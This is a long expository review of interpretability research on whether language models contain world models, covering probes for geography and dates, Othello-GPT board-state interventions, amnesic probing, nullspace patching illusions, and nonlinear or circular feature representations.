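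Averaging word vectors identifies a place poorly, because "Columbia University" becomes a mixture of everything called Columbia and every university. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which assigns one fixed vector to each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to it and the articles linked with it. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places that have such a vector. The two numbers in each cell are for latitude and longitude. "Order within countries" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average.

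| Source of the vectors | R² | Order within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

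The article vectors have two advantages over the language models. Barenholtz specified which article each name referred to, and the dataset comes from Wikipedia. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and treats the result as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough for most of the score once somebody has identified the place.

Still, R² understates what the language models add. Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must be fairly accurate about most places and badly wrong about some, while the article vectors are moderately wrong about nearly all of them. A typical error of 2,448 km is about the distance from Paris to Moscow, and Llama-2's 758 km is somewhat less than the distance from Paris to Berlin.

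Barenholtz argues that the advantage lies mostly in getting the country right. On a slightly larger set of places, Llama-2-7B scored only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on ordering places within countries. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country removed all order within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

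But the activations contain more information about order within countries than these predictions show. Barenholtz subtracted from them everything that a linear function of country membership could predict. A new probe could then no longer recover absolute coordinates (R² of at most 0.01), but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had (correlations of 0.55 and 0.53). The original probe presumably used its weights mainly for the large differences between countries. When Barenholtz also removed whatever static vectors could predict in the remainder, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Llama-2 therefore contains some order within countries that a linear function of the static vectors doesn't capture.

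Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, supports this. All its places are in one country, and the Llama-2-7B probe had an R² of 0.80, well above the 0.46 that Garg got from spelling. A model with only country features couldn't achieve this score, though features for individual states could account for much of it.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz's hardest test left out one continent at a time, and every method did worse than guessing the mean. Llama-2-7B's R² over all the left-out continents was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This looks like strong evidence against a map, since a probe that had found true directions for latitude and longitude should work anywhere.

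For longitude, however, a network with a perfect globe would fail too. Suppose that it stores a place on the equator at longitude $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If a researcher fits a linear probe on places spread evenly from 20°W to 150°E, its prediction in degrees is about

$$65 + 71\sin(\theta - 65°).$$

In that range, the predictions are usually within about ten degrees of the truth. For a place at 100°W, in the Americas, the probe predicts 47°E, an error of 147 degrees. Llama-2-7B's median longitude error for the Americas was similar, at about 152 degrees, so this result can't distinguish an inaccurate map from one that represents the Earth as round.

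That explanation doesn't work for latitude. Distance above or below the plane of the equator increases steadily with latitude, so if the model stored a globe, a linear probe for latitude should carry over fairly well from one continent to another. The probe's failure to do so in Llama-2 suggests that the model's features for different continents don't share a single north–south direction, or that the probe relied on other features that happened to predict latitude in the continents it was fitted on.

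### Dates

On dates, the article vectors came even closer to the language model. They predicted the year of a historical figure's death with an R² of 0.80, and Llama-2-7B's 0.82 wasn't reliably better. Neither set of predictions ordered people within a century to any useful degree. A predictor that gave only the correct century would still score an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because errors within a century are small compared with a range of almost 3,000 years.

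Barenholtz again describes this as coarse sorting, but the criticism seems weaker here than it does for countries, because anyone who can assign people to the right centuries and put the centuries in order has a timeline. The activations do seem to contain the order. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a century out of the sample, the 70B model's proximity error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, though the neighbouring centuries were still in the sample. When Barenholtz left out a fifth of the people at a time, in blocks of consecutive years, Llama-2-7B's R² fell to 0.19, but the static vectors all scored below zero.

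Release dates are probably the strongest evidence for a map in the language model. Garg found that spelling predicts them with an R² of only 0.16, compared with 0.79 for Llama-2-7B and 0.89 for the 70B model. The spelling score is low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works on the same side of the train-test split, so recognising a singer's name couldn't help. Barenholtz didn't test static vectors on this dataset.

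### Newer models

The largest transformer in Barenholtz's comparison was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Barenholtz notes that much larger models may contain more than coarse sorting. Researchers working on newer models have mostly studied different questions.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used commercial models from companies including OpenAI and Google that turn a whole text into one vector. They took a few examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late presidential speeches, subtracted one group's vectors from the other's, and ranked all the texts along the resulting direction, without fitting a probe. This recovered meaningful chronological and geographic order. Because the method uses so few labels, it has much less opportunity than a ridge probe to learn the geometry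 from them. But word statistics could also produce such a direction, since speeches from the same decade share vocabulary.

Language models still seem to have difficulty with city maps. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, the coordinates of points in Los Angeles and London and asked them to describe the locations. They compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Two of the models scored below a baseline that picked another listing's description at random, and Gemma scored only slightly above it. The baseline had an unfair advantage, because a random listing is already written in the style of a listing. Even so, the result gives no sign that models of this size have the detailed city maps that Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated.

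Chu and colleagues then trained the models on descriptions from some parts of each city and tested them on others. Models given coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions from the training areas, but models given a continuous encoding of position, in which nearby points have similar vectors, did better in the unseen areas. Good recall of places therefore didn't guarantee that a model could fill in the gaps between them, which a map should let it do.

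The choice between linear and nonlinear probes may also matter more when a model has to work out a map from local descriptions. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that, after training on such descriptions, a model's activations linearly encoded the coordinates of places, but nonlinear probes were more accurate. In Llama-2, nonlinear probes had made almost no difference.

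### Can word statistics contain a map?

Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the real world and not just "superficial statistics". Barenholtz's comparison undermines that inference, because static embeddings are about as clear a case of word statistics as there is. But learning word statistics and learning a coherent representation of the world may not be alternatives.

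The definition of a structure-preserving world model doesn't restrict how its match with the world came about. Someone with only a table of driving distances between cities could calculate a good map, and it would still count as a map even though it came entirely from the table. If Karkada and colleagues are right, word co-occurrences are a noisy version of such a table.

A map's origin doesn't seem to disqualify it. But anyone who accepts this for Llama-2 has to accept it for word2vec too, which makes having a map of the world much less impressive. Llama-2's map would be better than word2vec's, but not the first of its kind. This is compatible with Barenholtz's conclusion, which is only that decoding can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, not that language models have no world model.

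The Middle-earth result complicates the reply because it suggests that text can have a decodable geography even when the places don't exist, so the structure comes from what the writer described. For real places, as with capital cities, the text and the facts usually agree, so an ordinary probe score can't distinguish between them.

Barenholtz suggests testing items whose true location differs from what the surrounding words suggest. The Falkland Islands are a good example. English-speaking people live there under British institutions, so word associations should shift the islands' predicted location towards Britain, about 12,000 km from their true position off Argentina. A model could still place them correctly by memorising that one fact, so the test would need many such places, all absent from the data used to fit the probe.

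## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe's score can't show whether a network uses a property, so researchers test this with interventions. These showed that a network trained on the board game Othello chooses its moves partly from an internal record of the board. In other networks, probes could easily decode a property that made no difference to the network's behavior.

### Idle information

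Take a network that answers whether a place is north or south of the equator. At one layer it has two activations for each place, the latitude $h_1$ and the longitude $h_2$. The next layer computes

$$y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

and the network answers "north" if $y$ is positive. For Nairobi the activations are (−1, 37), so $y$ is −1. A probe for longitude can put all its weight on the second activation and get an R² of 1. But if a researcher replaces 37 with −74, the longitude of New York, $y$ is still −1 and the answer is still "south". The longitude is perfectly decodable and completely idle.

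In real networks the idle part is usually a set of directions rather than a particular entry of the vector. If later layers receive the activations $h$ only through a matrix $W$, then adding to $h$ any vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$ has no effect on those layers, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. These vectors make up the nullspace of $W$, which can be large. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, where each MLP computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. A probe on the activations could find a property in any of these dimensions.

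### Properties the task doesn't need

Training rewards a network only for its output, so it does little to remove unneeded information from a network with spare capacity. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep such information. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, they trained only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. They then used a small MLP to probe for tense on sentences in the past and present tenses. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and 50% for chance.

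Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to predict whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect the "c" well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks did the task equally well but encoded less about the "c", which suggests that networks encode irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

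These results show that a property can be decodable without having been useful in training. They don't quite show that later layers ignore it, because nobody changed the property inside the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made such a change in BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They fitted a linear probe, removed its directions from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

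| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

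BERT clearly depends on part of speech, since removing that information does far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries are also easy to decode, but BERT predicts words slightly better without them. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical relations, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, which destroys nearly everything.

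BERT may leave phrase boundaries unused only in its last layer. Elazar and colleagues removed them there, in a test where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to between 56% and 57%, and removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them in the last layer. So a claim that a network doesn't use a property should specify the layer and the task.

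### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, one playing black and the other white. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from where it was played, and which moves are legal depends on the whole board.

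Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, corresponding to the squares that are empty when the game starts. They gave the network no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. It hadn't just memorised games, since the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games.

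They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying 20.4% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. MLP probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the trained network but 25.4% in the untrained one. An MLP probe might work out the board by itself, but if these had, they should also have done much better than linear probes on the untrained network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

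To test whether the network used this representation, they edited the activations $x$ until the probe reported a different board, with one disc flipped:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the new board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The edit had to be repeated at several layers, because later layers also use activations that it hadn't changed. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back.

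If the network uses the representation, editing it should change the network's predictions to the legal moves for the new board. When the new board had $N$ legal moves, Li, Hopkins and colleagues took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Every illegal move in the top $N$ takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and the edited network must have made no errors in at least 94% of cases.

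Another 1,000 cases used boards that can't occur in a legal game. The average number of errors was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is hard to explain if the network matches move sequences to memorised replies, because no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both, so it only has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, whichever colour they are. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the same network classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

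| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Always choosing the likeliest colour for each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $s$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $p$ be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when $s$ and $p$ match, so the network stores

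$$m = sp, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s = mp.$$

To recover the colour $s$, a probe has to multiply $m$ by $p$, which a weighted sum can't do. Over the four possible combinations, $s$ averages zero whether $m$ is +1 or −1, and the same is true for $p$, so the best linear prediction of colour is a guess. An MLP can multiply two signs easily. A linear probe can still find the empty squares, because whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. If about half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the rest, it will be right about 75% of the time, which matches the observed accuracy.

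The new labels also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction $w$ for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha w.$$

They scored the results in the same way as Li, Hopkins and colleagues.

| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Edit using the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
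|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simple edit, adding a vector, worked at least as well and is more convincing evidence because it changes the activations along only one direction. The researchers chose that direction because it matched the board, not because of its effect on the moves. An edit found by gradient descent through an MLP can change the activations in complicated ways that nobody understands.

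Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and to use its internal board in at least one of them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. It may use simpler shortcuts when few squares are left, a possibility that later work on heuristics inside Othello-GPT explored further. But editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

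### Beakers, cups and video games

Othello-GPT has nothing else to learn, so it can devote all its capacity to the board, while a model trained on ordinary text has far more to keep track of. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which came before the Othello work, studied two such models, BART and T5, after training them further on stories about simple situations. One set describes the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from text adventure games.

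They used a linear probe to decode what was true at the end of each text. For the beakers, the probe on T5 got the contents of 75.5% of individual beakers right, but got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts. Assuming that nothing had changed was right for 62.7% of individual beakers, and a probe on an untrained network was right for 64.9%, so the margin over these baselines is modest. The margin is larger for complete situations, where both baselines scored 0.4% or less. In the adventure games, the probe on T5 recovered 53.8% of complete situations, compared with 11.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

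Li, Nye and Andreas used two texts that opened with the same description of some beakers. One beaker was then drained in the first text, and a different one in the second. They ran the model on the first text, but replaced its activations on the opening description of the beaker drained in the second text with those from the second text. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction then made sense for two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

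The swapped activations came from words that were identical in the two texts, so swapping static word embeddings would have done nothing. The information about the drained beaker must have come from the model's processing of context. But the swap replaced whole activation vectors, not just the part that the probe had read. It shows that the model uses information about the beaker in those vectors, but not that it uses the information in the linear form that the probe found.

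In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) edited specific directions in a language model's activations. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes could decode the spatial relation almost perfectly. In a three-dimensional subspace of the activations, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" nearly matched the direction for "diagonally above and right". But in the full activation space, such sums were about 67 degrees away from the directions they should have matched.

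Tehenan and colleagues then added a direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. In 100 attempts per relation, the model gave the intended answer 100 times for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several tokens long, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, had the fewest successes.

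Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than the Othello results. Adding a direction for "above" might make the model more likely to write the word "above" without changing anything that functions as the cup's position. When the researchers edited one square in Othello, the predictions for *other* squares changed as the rules require. A similar test for the cup would check whether the edit changes the model's answer to a question that depends on the cup's position, such as whether it would land on the table if it fell.

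Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two systems that were built as world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which had learned to predict what happens next in the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes decoded the score and the positions of objects, and nonlinear probes raised R² by at most 0.06. When Zhang shifted the activations along the probes' directions, the models' predictions changed too, with a correlation above 0.95. This is good evidence that the models use these directions, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, because the correlation would still be perfect if the ball always moved only a tenth as far as intended.

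### When a successful edit misleads

An edit can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three activations and then adds them up with fixed weights:

$$x \;\to\; h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\to\; y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third activation carries $x$ to the output. The first contains $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

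Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in information from a run on 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant activations. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch takes the difference between the two runs in the disconnected activation and adds part of it to the dormant one, which is always 0 in a normal run. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction. Copying the first two activations in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

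Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John handing something over, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient, partly by tracking which name came first. They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP's activations that would reverse this information. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. But patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference, and when they removed the part of the direction in the nullspace, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream made the model favour the wrong name on average, both before and after they removed the nullspace part.

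Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation will usually lie partly in the nullspace. They apply the check to the third activation in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove its nullspace part, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the check seems to wrongly reject this activation.

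The result of this calculation depends on whether we rescale the remaining part of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length one. The patching formula requires this, and it makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same remainder. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the check works.

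Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components contribute to an answer. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether this MLP contributes in normal runs. The comparison with patching the whole MLP is more informative and suggests that the MLP contributes little.

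The problem is probably less serious for the Othello experiments. Makelov and colleagues' method searches for directions that change the output, so it can easily select a dormant one. A linear probe is fitted to labels, and an activation that never varies doesn't help distinguish them. In the tiny network, a ridge probe for $x$ would split its weight between the first and third activations and give the second none. Still, adding a large enough multiple of any direction can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it usually works.

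Edits can also fail because the network still has the information elsewhere or can recover it. In a test where BERT could see the word, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of its first seven layers. Probes on later layers still recovered most of that information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points lower. Editing Othello-GPT similarly required changes at several layers.

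### Which definitions require use

The basic definition of a structure-preserving world model doesn't require the network to use it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model, in the sense of the earlier Othello papers, as a representation or mapping of a world that is ideally a homomorphism. Othello-GPT would satisfy this even if no later layer used its board representation. Stricter definitions do require use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "causal" condition requires that the world model predict some aspect of the output, and the philosophers' exploitation conditions require that the match with the world help explain the system's success. Othello-GPT is a comparatively easy case for the philosophers because its task is to predict legal moves, and the board determines which moves are legal.

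A predictive world model does have to be used, because the network's predictions must come from the state it tracks. If Othello-GPT kept a perfect record of the board but chose its moves from a separate list of memorised games, its correct predictions wouldn't come from that record.

A causal world model requires use for a similar reason, since the network has to work out its answers about changes from what it represents. But a network can use a representation without having a causal world model. In these experiments, the researcher makes the change and the network only responds to the result. Othello-GPT could give the legal moves for an edited board just by having learned which moves are legal on which boards, without representing how a move flips discs.

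## Can a network have a world model that no linear probe finds?

Yes, at least small networks can. Some recurrent networks solve a memory task using an internal record that linear probes can't read. In large language models, the best-known alternatives to linear encoding are curves, such as a circle of weekdays, but a linear probe can still find these if the researcher picks suitable labels. More flexible probes would catch more of these cases, but a flexible enough probe can find almost anything in almost any network.

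### Two switches and a clock

Suppose a stairwell light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. A network stores the switches' positions as two activations, $a$ and $b$, which are 1 for up and 0 for down.

| $a$ | $b$ | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe for the light predicts $w_1a + w_2b + c$. Its predictions for the first and last rows add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, and so do its predictions for the two middle rows. But the correct answers add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so no weights can work. The best the probe can do is predict 0.5 every time, which gives an R² of 0. If the network had a third activation equal to the product $ab$, the probe would be perfect, because

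$$\text{light} = a + b - 2ab.$$

This function is called "exclusive or" (XOR). The network with two activations isn't missing any facts about the stairwell, since a probe for either switch would score 1. Linear probes for disc colour failed on Othello-GPT for the same reason, until researchers relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours".

Now suppose a network stores the time of day, $t$ hours after midnight, as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta = 2\pi t/24$. For times spread evenly over the day, the best linear probe for $t$ predicts about

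$$12 - 7.6\sin\theta,$$

with an R² of only 0.61. It puts 11 p.m. at about 2 p.m. and 1 a.m. at about 10 a.m. The problem is midnight, where neighbouring points on the circle have labels close to 24 and close to 0. Probes for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ would both score 1, and anyone could then work out the hour from the two numbers.

A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong label. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, for example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines of text. They made little progress with probes at first and later realised that they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. A probe can also fail because it was applied to the wrong layer. If a network computes $ab$ in its tenth layer, a probe for the light will fail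 on the ninth and succeed on the tenth. Sometimes the network stores the right quantity, but in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### Storing a list by size

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, that networks store some concepts this way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a counterexample to the strong version, that networks store all concepts this way.

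They trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the network had to reproduce the sequence from a single vector. Networks with 48 to 1,024 activations all learned the task, and even the smallest got 95% of sequences exactly right.

The smallest networks stored each token at a different scale, much as a decimal number stores digits. Suppose a network stores the digits 7, 3 and 5 as 7 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 7.35. If the digits are random, a linear probe on this number predicts the first one with an R² of 0.99, the second with 0.01 and the third with 0.0001. But it is easy to recover them in order by subtracting the 7, then the 0.3. The networks similarly added up the vectors for all the tokens, with later tokens scaled down more. To repeat the sequence, a network outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives that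 token back as input and subtracts its contribution, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation.

In networks with 64 activations, neither linear nor MLP probes could decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe designed to decode and remove one token at a time was 98% accurate. To test whether the networks used these codes, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace tokens in the stored sequence and checked whether the network repeated the edited version. The table shows how often these edits worked under three assumptions about the format.

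| Assumed format | 48 activations | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A flat subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The small networks clearly depend on scale, probably because 64 dimensions leave little room to distinguish all 270 combinations of 30 symbols and nine positions by direction. The onion code needs only 30 directions. Editing by scale also works on the large networks (last row), even though they have a separate subspace for each position, so a successful edit doesn't identify a unique format.

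The world state in this task is the part of the sequence that the network hasn't yet repeated. The small networks track this state and predict correctly from it, so they have a predictive world model, though of a tiny world. A linear probe would miss most of the state, but it could find the next token at the step where the network outputs it, because the network computes each output with a linear map.

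It is unclear how far this result extends. The onion code only suits a list that the network will go through in order. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suspect that large language models might have similar codes, since these models also have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small vector.

### Days and months in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week or the months of the year arranged in order around them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

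They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. On these prompts, they fitted linear probes for the cosine and sine of each day's position in the week. To test whether the models use this information, they moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did, so the models use the information in the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

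The circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis if it is taken to mean that every feature lies along a single line. But each circle lies in a plane that linear probes can find, and Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in this wider sense.

Circles can also arise from word statistics alone. The theory that Karkada and colleagues use to explain maps in word embeddings also predicts circles for words that form a cycle. Take the four seasons in order, and suppose that the association is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for opposites:

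$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Once we subtract the average, the seasons vary along (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which both have eigenvalue 1. Using these as coordinates puts the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. A circle could therefore be a by-product of training on text, and the model might not use its shape in its calculations.

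Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition, it tended to output 14. For questions such as what month is twenty months after October, which the model often got wrong, the patched output showed that 63% of the time it had still computed the right sum but had gone wrong in converting it to a month.

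Probes found the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer tested. At the end of the question, where the model works out the answer, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. The model had already combined the two numbers by layer 18, but it represented the sum using other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. A researcher who looked only for a circle of months in layer 18 could have wrongly concluded that the answer wasn't there.

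These results are consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Moving a point on the circle from August to May changes the month the model starts from, and the model can then add in its usual way. The model needs the circle to identify the month but doesn't seem to need its shape for the calculation.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Other experiments suggest that the shape does matter. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama's average activations for each weekday and moved the activations along it. The model's preferred answer changed in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve also matched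 differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did, with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.999 instead of 0.36 for people's ages.

But a curve through seven points doesn't show that the model uses the spaces between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) repeated the experiment in layer 2, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had worked in layer 28, close to the output. In the early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each weekday and then quickly on the way to the next.

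Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between days on the circle represent times of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested after finding that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. They found the same shift, but phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, which shows that the model does encode the time of day, but outside the circle.

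For weekdays, the circle looks more like seven separate states in the right order than a continuous scale. A linear probe for each day would find nearly everything the model uses, and a curved readout might report an in-between position that the model doesn't use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to work this way, because there are no real days between Monday and Tuesday.

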